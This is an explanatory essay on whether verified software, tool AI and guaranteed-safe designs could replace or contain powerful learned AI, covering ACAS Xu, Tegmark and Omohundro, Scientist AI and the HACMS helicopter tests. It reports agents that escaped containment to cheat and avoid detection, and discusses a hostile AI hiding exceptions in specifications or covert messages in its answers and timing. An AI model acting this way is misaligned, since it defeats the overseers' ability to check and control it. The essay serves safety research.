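Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the 45 networks never report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, within certain ranges of distance and speed. But one network violated a requirement about when it may change its previous advice, and Reluplex timed out on another requirement. Newer tools can check most of these properties in seconds.

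These proofs cover only parts of the networks' behaviour. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on successive pieces of advice and on how both aircraft respond. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle have led it to accept a false claim.

Engineers can also combine the table and the networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the networks where a proof shows that their advice is acceptable and keeping the relevant parts of the table for the rest. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but the drone never relies on advice that nobody could verify.

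ACAS Xu is the strongest of the four cases for using a learned model at a critical step. The engineers had a good reason to replace the table, a precise standard to compare the networks with, and networks small enough to analyse. An LLM has billions of parameters and no table of right answers, so Reluplex's success is very little evidence that anyone could verify an LLM that reads the shop's refund requests.

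### Editing 10,000 calls

Suppose a company moves its code to the safer version of `total` and has to edit 10,000 calls. Each `total(a, n)` must become `total(&a[..n])`, which passes only the first *n* entries. A model that gets 99.5% of the edits right leaves this many wrong:

10,000 × 0.005 = 50

The company could instead have a model write a script for the common patterns. If the script is correct and covers 95% of the calls, the model has to edit only the remaining 500 by hand:

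500 × 0.005 = 2.5

This may be too optimistic, because the script leaves the model with the unusual calls. If the model gets only 95% of those right, 25 will be wrong, which is still half as many as before.

Now suppose the script has ten rules that each handle 950 calls, and one rule is faulty. It writes `total(&a)` and forgets *n*, so the function adds up the whole list, including any old values in the unused part. If none of those 950 lists is full and the old values matter, all 950 calls are wrong:

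| Method | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
| The model edits all 10,000 | 50 |
| A correct script edits 9,500, the model edits 500 | 2.5 |
| The same, with one faulty rule out of ten | 952.5 |

The faulty script makes 19 times as many mistakes as the model, but they are much easier to find. A reviewer who checks 50 calls at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one script mistake, compared with 22% for the model's 50 scattered mistakes. The reviewer can then correct the rule and rerun the script, whereas correcting one of the model's mistakes leaves the other 49.

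On average, the script makes fewer wrong calls than the model only if its rules are more reliable than the model's individual edits. If each rule had a 0.5% chance of being completely wrong, the expected number of wrong calls would be 9,500 × 0.005 + 2.5 = 50, the same as for the model. The rules should be more reliable, since an engineer can read and test ten rules far more carefully than 9,500 edits.

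A mistake in a nearly correct rule is harder to catch. If most lists are full, forgetting *n* might affect only 20 of the 950 calls, and a reviewer who checks 50 calls at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. Testing the rule on a partly full list would expose the mistake immediately.

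## The proposal to deploy verified tools instead of powerful AI

The shop prefers gcc to an LLM because it wants a program that works. Some AI risk researchers would also like ordinary verified programs to replace powerful AI, but they worry less about wrong answers than about AI that pursues goals nobody gave it or helps someone make a weapon. A one-line permission rule can't do either of those things, and if programs like it could deliver most of the benefits of advanced AI, nobody would need to let the dangerous systems act in the world.

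Recent incidents have made the worry about goals less hypothetical. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

### Tool AI

The oldest version of the proposal does not involve verification. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted future superintelligent AI to have a "Friendly" goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 experts had checked the argument for such a goal and found no fault with it. He thought building tools would be safer. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it.

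A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely effects of *A* and the alternatives, while the agent carries out *A*.

Suppose the shop wants the most profitable price for a lamp. Both versions find the same price. The tool displays it next to the sales it predicts at other prices, while the agent changes the price on the website. If there is too little data, the tool can recommend collecting more, but it doesn't collect it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate finding the best option from acting on it in nearly all the software of the time. With an LLM, they can still leave out the software that lets it act, but they can no longer read off a score for each option as they could with a route planner.

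A chatbot that only answers questions is therefore a tool AI, even though it is an unverified learned model. Conversely, a verified program can act without human approval, as AWS's authorization engine does over a billion times a second.

Verified code can also do harm. A criminal could use a verified encryption library to lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, and the proof would only make the encryption more reliable. A proof can fail to account for something the program can do. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) describes a program that is proved to stop within a day but rewrites itself and keeps running.

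### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing a particular task. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, such as designing networks and testing them. As AI automates those tasks, AI technology improves faster and faster, but no single system has to rewrite itself. The collection is general because it includes the service of developing new services.

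Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. More knowledge of physics or philosophy might improve its translations, but the task doesn't require acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. The system also doesn't contain the tools for building new AI, and it stays the same after its release, so its developers can test it thoroughly beforehand.

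This translator performs a narrow task but has broad knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "narrow" for a system whose knowledge is limited to one field. It also suggests limiting which actions a system can take and how far ahead it can plan. A law that allowed only narrow systems would have to define "narrow", because a translator with superhuman knowledge of chemistry is narrow in Drexler's sense but not in the paper's.

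Drexler's services can be opaque learned models. Developers control them from outside by limiting each one's information and computing power. Drexler warns that people could use the services maliciously, for example to build dangerous agents.

In the slide talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The description has held up less well than the prescription. Companies do sell AI as a service, but according to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2025 the leading ones were concentrating on agents that could do almost any task.

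### Learn with a network, run ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, brought verification into the proposal. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Train a neural network until it does the task well.
2. Have another AI study the network and rewrite what it learned as ordinary code.
3. Have people write a specification, with help from AI.
4. Have an AI prove that the code meets the specification, and check the proof with a program short enough for people to understand.
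5. Deploy the code and not the network, on hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning, but not at running what they have learned. A small change to a network's parameters makes a small change in its errors, so training can improve it gradually, whereas changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently. Proving properties of the network itself looks hopeless to them, at least for language models, because its inner workings are too messy.

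The second step depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. A capable enough LLM could skip this step and write the code directly.

### Extracting addition from a network

Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, illustrated the scheme with binary addition, and Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, published the details. Adding binary numbers works like adding decimal ones, except that you carry at 2 instead of 10. In binary, 6 is 110 and 3 is 011. Starting from the right:

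| Digit of 6 | Digit of 3 | Carried in | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, read from the bottom up, are 1001, which is 9.

Michaud and colleagues trained a small network that processes one pair of digits at a time and keeps only two numbers, its hidden state, between pairs. They did not give it a rule for carrying. When they plotted 10,000 of these hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters. The clusters corresponded to the four possible combinations of two binary digits, the digit just written and the carry.

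The extraction program replaces each hidden state with the two digits for its cluster. The next state then depends on four digits, two remembered and two new, so a table with 16 rows describes everything the network does. The program looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. If *c* and *d* are the new digits and *b* is the carry, it finds:

digit written = *b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *d*

new carry = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, otherwise 0

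The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. In the third row of the example, *b* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0, so the formulas give a written digit of 0 and a carry of 1, which is correct.

The team then translated the extracted program into Dafny by hand and added the annotations that Dafny needed to prove it correct. Tegmark described the result as covering "any numbers whatsoever", but the published proof covers numbers with ten binary digits. There are only about a million pairs of such numbers, so a computer could have tested them all and no proof was needed. The program also keeps only the last ten binary digits of the answer, so 1,000 + 100 comes out as 76. The example is still useful because it shows all the software steps working together.

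### How far extraction got

Michaud and colleagues tried the method on 62 small tasks involving lists of numbers, such as adding up the last three entries. It produced a correct Python program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples and wrote code directly, solved 30. Only 19 tasks were solved by both, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably do much better.

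The team had discarded any task that a network failed to learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure only the extraction step. Extraction failed when the hidden states didn't form clean clusters. For example, to decide whether a list contained more 0s or more 1s, the network used a continuous quantity, which the method couldn't convert into digits. The networks were also tiny. The largest hidden state had 81 numbers, while an LLM has billions of parameters.

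Extracted code isn't always easy to understand. One program for adding the last five numbers stores them and adds them up. Another gets the same answers by starting variables at values such as 198 and 483, then repeatedly adding and subtracting them from one another. Either program could be proved correct, but an engineer would learn much more from reading the first.

### Tegmark's conjecture

Michaud and colleagues hoped to extend their method to transformers, the kind of network behind LLMs. By November 2025 Tegmark was promoting the more direct route. In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks and instead use them to discover algorithms and turn those into software by vericoding. Tegmark's analogy was that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code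 and verify it rather than make him the pilot.

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. Cats can't write down anything they know, while people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into code. By this reasoning, a network close to superintelligence would be very good at putting what it knows into verified programs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had raised the concern that an AI able to do this might have to be so advanced that the method would arrive too late. Under the conjecture, the powerful network will still exist, so the proposal depends on people not deploying it.

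Comparing cats with people gives only weak evidence for a trend. Even if the conjecture is right, the number of abilities that nobody can extract could keep growing. Suppose one network can do 100 useful things and can turn 20 of them into code, which leaves 80. A later network can do 1,000 and turn 500 into code. The share turned into code has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number of things only the network can do has also risen, from 80 to 500, so companies would have more reason to deploy it.

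Vericoding's rapid progress is good evidence that AI can write verified programs for tasks that people can specify. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because it doesn't measure how much of a model's own knowledge the programs capture. An LLM can already summarize the shop's complaints, and no ordinary program does this nearly as well. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could choose many tasks that successive models can do, ask each model to write programs that do them without a model, and check whether the share of successes rises from one model to the next.

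Some of an LLM's knowledge may be easier to move into a database than to verify. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested that most of an LLM's parameters store facts and only a small part holds algorithms. Engineers could then put the facts in a database and prove properties of the algorithms. They could prove that the program looks up the right entry, but not that the entry is true.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

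Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that doesn't require anyone to replace the network. Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. A system in this family has three parts besides the AI:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
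- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

The world model is the main addition to ordinary verification. A specification for a sorting program only has to relate its input to its output. Verifying that a self-driving car won't hit anyone also requires a description of how the car, other drivers and pedestrians move.

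Errors in that description weaken the guarantee even when the proof is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each decision, the guaranteed probability of an hour without an accident falls from 100% to about 96.5%. This is a lower bound, since most errors wouldn't cause an accident, but it is still far too low for a car.

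Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited, to descriptions proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest grade of specification is a complete account of everything people want, which nobody is close to writing.

Their examples vary just as widely. An LLM could translate C into Rust, with a specification requiring the new program to behave like the old one and avoid certain security flaws. For this task, the world model only has to describe the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A system that diagnoses patients would need a model of the human body.

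The AI can remain an opaque network as long as the verifier can check it or its output. Dalrymple and colleagues mention replacing networks with verified code as a complementary approach. Parts of the world model may also be learned, which makes them harder to trust. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that formal tools can analyse, and keep updating them. The proposal is still mostly a research plan, although some methods can already measure how far a learned model departs from its environment.

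### AI as readable code

Another proposal, constructability, would avoid large networks in deployed systems without requiring proofs. LLMs would write an AI system as ordinary code and improve it through small changes that people and other programs could review. Proponents cite the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, programmers raised its rating by more than 700 points with hand-written code while keeping the code about the same length.

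An early prototype recognized flowers by combining small networks, including one for petals and one for the disk in the middle. It was right a little under 80% of the time, compared with 92% for a single ordinary network. An engineer can see which part made a mistake, but each part is still a learned model. Under the proposal, the LLM that writes the code would stay in a restricted environment, and only code that had passed tests and reviews would leave it.

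Tests and reviews are easier to apply than proofs to tasks such as recognizing flowers, where nobody has an exact specification. But they give weaker protection if the LLM deliberately hides something in its code.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to keep a powerful learned model but remove its goals, in a design they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They would use it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more advanced AI safely.

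To check an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm under each theory and weight it by how probable the theory is, given the data *D*:

P(harm) = sum over all theories *T* of P(*T* given *D*) × P(harm if *T* is true)

Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch at the shop. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the patch is harmless and has a 0.1% chance of causing damage. The other is that it turns off the login check, which would cause damage 80% of the time. The total is:

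0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 8.1%

If the shop accepts a risk of at most 1%, the system blocks the patch. A model that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the patch.

Predictions can also change what happens, as when a forecast affects an election. To keep the system from steering events this way, Bengio and colleagues would ask it about an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation should bring it closer to that solution.

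Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop this design, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In June 2026 the organization published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns a model trained on statements labelled with their context, so that the model can distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true". The paper argues that such a model could predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. This argument is about a training method, and it gives much less assurance than a machine-checked proof about a finished network. The paper also acknowledges that its guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

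### Replace the model or watch it

The proposals share a suspicion of powerful agents but would verify very different things:

| Proposal | What someone verifies | What remains learned | Main risk it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Nothing, necessarily | Possibly the whole tool | An AI acts on its own conclusions |
| AI services | Nothing by proof, though developers test each service | Most of the services | One self-improving agent pursues broad goals |
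| Extraction or vericoding | The deployed code and, in the 2023 version, the hardware | The network that finds the algorithm | People lose control of AI or misuse it |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The AI or its output, relative to a world model | Often the AI, and sometimes parts of the world model | An autonomous system causes harm |
| Constructability | Nothing by proof, though people review and test the code | Small networks and the LLM that writes the code | A large network hides dangerous behaviour |
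| Scientist AI | The reasoning behind its training, but not the trained model | The whole predictor | The AI develops goals, or another agent does harm |

Only the extraction and vericoding schemes fully match the proposal to deploy verified tools instead of powerful AI. Scientist AI is nearly the opposite because it is a powerful, unverified model, but it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense when it only answers questions.

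Statements from 2026 tend to propose using the safer system alongside powerful agents rather than replacing them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents LawZero's design as a way to monitor and block models that companies already run. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining Scientist AI's forecasts with independent verification and controls on the whole system. A company could adopt this approach without giving up its agents, which makes it easier to accept than Tegmark's proposal, but it relies more on the predictor being right.

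### Rules about what may run

In the 2023 talk, Tegmark also said it should be illegal to release AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most things people can) without at least a numerical limit on its risk, just as companies can't sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want developers to carry the burden of proof once a system's capabilities or risks pass some threshold.

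Tegmark and Omohundro propose that hardware enforce such rules. A DNA synthesizer would not make a sequence without a proof that it was safe, and a drone would not take off without one. They would apply these controls first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Terrorists who used AI to design a virus would face a separate check at every stage, from designing the virus to releasing it by drone.

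Some of their suggestions don't require anyone to understand the AI. A chip could work only in certain places, or stop after a set date. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut down every system using such chips by withholding the tokens. In these cases engineers verify the chip, and the program running on it can be any learned model.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the required specification to match the risk, so a proof that a program is safe needn't also show that it works well. The shop could in principle qualify to run its complaint summarizer by proving that the program can send data only to the support desk, even though nobody can prove that its summaries are good.

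## Whether a world of verified tools would be safer

People who recommend verified tools as protection against AI risk may be making any of three claims:

- Verified parts make software safer.
- Verified parts make society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage.
- Verified parts make powerful AI itself safe.

If the shop replaces its login code with a verified version, its software is safer because some kinds of break-in no longer work. If thousands of hospitals and water companies did the same, criminals with a powerful AI would do less harm, so society would be more resilient. But the AI would be as dangerous as before, and could still help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. To make powerful AI safe, people would have to stop deploying it, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, or put something verified between it and the world, as in Guaranteed Safe AI.

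### Competition from agents

Tools that only return answers have to compete with agents that act on their own answers. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects the tools to lose, partly because people are slow. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time each decision takes, a faster computer can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay at a trading firm, so even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the firm's speed. A rival without an overseer could go much faster. People can also make the results worse. Human players used to improve the play of the chess programs they worked with, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

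Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to look at next. Suppose one of the last 1,000 changes to the shop's code introduced a bug. An agent can find it in about ten tests by testing the middle version, seeing which half contains the bug, and repeating. A tool that gets a fixed set of test results may not have the ones it needs. A tool can narrow this gap by recommending the next test for a person to run, but the person adds a delay, so the argument about intelligence is partly an argument about speed.

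So far Gwern's prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 agents could write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, explains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone can ask the tool for the best next action, have a short program carry it out, and repeat. Omohundro answered in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a powerful AI limited to taking formally stated problems and returning solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an agent could. That seems too optimistic, because people can't state many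 of their problems formally.

Competition matters less if everyone has to follow the same rules. Aircraft makers put up with slow and expensive certification because their competitors need it too. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A rule about powerful AI would also have to bind foreign competitors. Omohundro thinks governments could manage this more easily if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, but worries that models small enough for a phone could soon cause harm.

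David Dalrymple, who led the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, used to count on an international agreement. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026), he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt a safe method. He no longer considers this politically feasible, mainly because of a Chinese project, which Reuters reported in late 2025, to end the country's dependence on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down, even if the project ultimately fails. If the United States and China both signed an agreement and let inspectors check it, that would be strong evidence that he is wrong.

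### Skills that nobody can write down

Replacing powerful AI with verified code would require turning its skills into code. Hatfield-Dodds is happy to use explicit software wherever it works better, but expects machine learning to remain ahead on some tasks. Vision and language are the obvious candidates.

Suppose the shop wants a program that looks at a customer's photo and decides whether a lamp is cracked. A future model might write readable code for this, but to prove the code correct, someone would have to define which arrangements of 12 million pixels show a cracked lamp. The best available definition is probably a network trained on examples, and code proved to match that network would still make the network's mistakes.

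A good test of Tegmark's conjecture would therefore include comparing a vision program that has no trained parameters with a network on unfamiliar photos. Even if the program did as well as the network, it would still be unverified, though easier to inspect.

Guaranteed Safe AI checks a model's outputs rather than the model itself, so its supporters don't need to extract everything. Hatfield-Dodds says even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools, and Ammann largely agrees. Dalrymple now describes keeping a large network in a container and using it to develop ordinary software and small networks, each doing one job that people can check.

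One way to check a small network is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to verify. Suppose a network keeps a drone at a fixed height, and *x* is its current error in metres. After each correction, the error becomes *x*′. The certificate is the function *V*(*x*) = *x*², together with a proof that, for every error up to 10 metres:

*V*(*x*′) ≤ ½ × *V*(*x*)

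If this holds, a drone that starts within 10 metres of the right height never gets further away, and its error keeps shrinking towards zero for as long as it flies. The checker only has to examine a single correction rather than every possible flight. A suitable *V* may be very hard to find for a complicated system, but an untrusted AI can search for one. The method is promising for drones and power grids, where engineers can measure the error.

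### Who writes the specification

A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the code and the proof. Tegmark says that one can be written in 300 lines of Python. But if an AI also writes the specification, people have to trust that AI.

Suppose someone asks for an aircraft that nobody can fly into a building. One AI turns the request into a formal specification, and another writes the flight software and a proof that it meets the specification. Even if the second AI is hostile, a proof checker will reject any code that hasn't been proved to meet the specification. But if the first AI is hostile, it could define "building" to exclude one particular tower. The software could then pass the check and still hit the tower. If the specification runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers could easily miss the exception.

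LLMs already make mistakes in specifications, and deliberate errors would probably be harder to find. A proof also doesn't protect against people with bad intentions, who could specify an aircraft that flies into any building they choose, so somebody has to decide which specifications are acceptable.

Ammann would have human experts write the specifications and models of the world, with help from narrow AI systems that suggest changes and look for counterexamples. People should be able to audit the result in full. Many safety specifications can also be simpler than a full account of what people want, since they only have to list states that the system must never enter. This makes the objection less serious for a specification such as a temperature limit in a factory, but doesn't remove it. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann still treats it as an open question how much help people can get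 from AI that may not be aligned or reliable.

Researchers could measure the danger by having a model hide harmful exceptions in some specifications and asking experts to find them with whatever AI help they would normally use. If the experts missed many, a proof checker would offer little protection from a hostile AI.

A powerful AI could also hide messages in answers that meet the specification. If the shop asks for a delivery schedule and 1,024 schedules are equally good, the choice between them can carry this much information:

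log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

After 1,000 schedules, the AI could have sent 10,000 bits, enough for a short program. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one answer is acceptable, as Djinnlang does. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit each time. A reader of Ammann's post pointed out that the AI might still send information through how long it takes to answer. To get a unique answer, people have to add rules for breaking ties, perhaps 50. The Cognitive Revolution reports Dalrymple's estimate that 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually run on such answers. Even if he is right, companies would want less restricted AI for the rest of the economy.

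### A drone and a fence

Even a perfect specification applies to a model of the world, not the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of Perseverance, a rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software had no internal faults, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

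Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still support a true guarantee, as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. This is called a sound overapproximation. Suppose a drone has to stay inside a fence. An unverified learned controller flies it at up to 10 metres per second. A simple backup controller can only brake, which slows the drone by 5 metres per second every second. With speed *v* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is:

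*v*² / (2*a*) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

A monitor checks the drone's position once a second. The drone can travel 10 metres before the next check and then needs 10 more to stop, so the monitor must switch to the backup whenever the fence is less than 20 metres away. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, provided the drone stays within its speed limit.

If a strong tailwind reduces the braking to 4, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop and can end up 2.5 metres outside the fence, even though the proof is correct. Following Ammann, the engineers could assume braking of only 2, which is worse than any wind they expect would cause. The stopping distance then becomes 25 metres, and the monitor must switch 35 metres from the fence. This model underestimates the braking on most flights, which is a safe error, but it makes the drone less useful because the learned controller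 can't use the outer 35 metres of the area. If the fence encloses a small yard, the drone can't do its job.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, doubts that anyone can build models that are both safe and useful in this sense. Replying to Ammann, he called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also said that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions about, for example, braking, and a monitor can detect when one of those assumptions fails.

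Safety is harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require a proof that a sequence is safe. Dickson thinks that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann instead proposes a cautious test that would reject a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies and miss a disease that attacked crops.

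Omohundro says the proposal was always for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and for the synthesizer to refuse to make anything else. The machine would not have to work out which DNA is safe. Engineers could plausibly verify a machine that checks a list, but the proof would not cover the board's decisions. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new.

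Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the proof to a particular device, but accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Weaker guarantees can still be useful even though, as Dickson rightly says, nobody should expect proofs that drones will never hurt anyone. The best way to settle the dispute would be to run a system such as a power grid controller for years and count how often it broke its guaranteed limits. If it broke them more often than the guarantee allowed, the model behind the guarantee was wrong. Success would still be little evidence that the approach works for chatbots, since Ammann considers natural language too open-ended for it. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when asked whether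 the method is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. This is a fair criticism of the claim that proofs will make powerful AI itself safe.

### Hacking a helicopter

Verified software has passed one demanding practical test. In HACMS, a DARPA programme in the 2010s, researchers used formal methods to protect a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after this work, with the source code and six weeks for each attempt.

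Before the changes, the hackers took over the quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that their helicopter was immune, but the hackers took control of it too.

The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors and ignored any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorized sender. After six weeks, the hackers had found no way in.

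For the next test, the researchers put the seL4 kernel on each vehicle's mission computer to separate two areas. One held the critical software, and the other ran Linux and the camera software, both unverified. The hackers received full administrator rights in the Linux area. During one flight of the quadcopter they destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They couldn't get out of the Linux area on the helicopter either, even in a later test with two pilots on board.

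These results are good evidence that verified parts make software safer. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers also redesigned the software and made the quadcopter check who was sending it commands. The same changes without proofs might have stopped the original attack. The test inside the Linux area is more convincing because the hackers started with full control of a neighbouring program, and only the separation between programs could stop them. The programme's scope excluded hardware faults and attacks that needed physical access.

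HACMS also offers a partial model for containing AI. The researchers made sure that the camera software couldn't interfere with the flight controls, but they didn't try to verify it or turn it into simpler code. Engineers are now doing the same with more autonomous software. In a simulated surveillance mission, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones, without modification, inside a virtual machine on seL4.

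An agent is harder to contain than a camera because it needs permission to do useful things. If the shop lets an agent issue refunds, even perfect isolation won't stop it from issuing bad ones. A verified rule could cap each refund at $50 and the daily total at $1,000, which would limit the damage without making the agent trustworthy. If the agent's job is to give advice, isolation protects even less, because harmful advice leaves through the same channel as good advice.

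### Protecting everyone else's software

Making society more resilient would take much more than securing one helicopter. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that this work has become urgent. With the help of AI, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in one month of 2026, which exceeded its total for the 15 months before that. Attackers can use similar models. Some used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system of Monterrey, a Mexican metropolitan area of more than five million people. Galois argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs because an attacker needs only one. The Firefox fixes still help defenders, but a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

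Cost used to make this hopeless for large systems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. If seL4's 10,000 lines took 8 person-years, which is optimistic, then Linux, at 40 million lines, would take:

8 × (40,000,000 / 10,000)² = 128 million person-years

The essay predicts that AI will speed up the work by perhaps 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and recommends staying well below 500,000 lines. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that these figures are much too pessimistic for simple properties such as not crashing. They may be less so for complete specifications.

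Even proofs that are easy to produce don't help if nobody installs the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, but most developers kept using OpenSSL because miTLS works differently and switching would have meant rewriting their applications. Operators of critical infrastructure can be slow to install even urgent security fixes. Verified code that fits into an existing library, as in Chrome, avoids much of this problem.

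Researchers could test the claim about resilience by comparing successful attacks and recovery times at similar water companies or hospitals that did and didn't install verified components. Attackers might switch to stolen passwords or bribed staff, so counting only the bugs that the proofs removed could overstate the benefit.

Verification could also help against biological threats without anyone having to prove that a virus is harmless. Dalrymple suggests verifying that an automated factory can make only protective masks. An AI could then help build such factories around the world without people worrying that they might produce drones.

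### How ARIA changed its plan

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified checkpoint for everything the AI does.

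One part of the programme would have paid a team to develop specialized AI for writing the necessary models and proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview published by ARIA, explains why Dalrymple cancelled it shortly before applications closed. General models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the required abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

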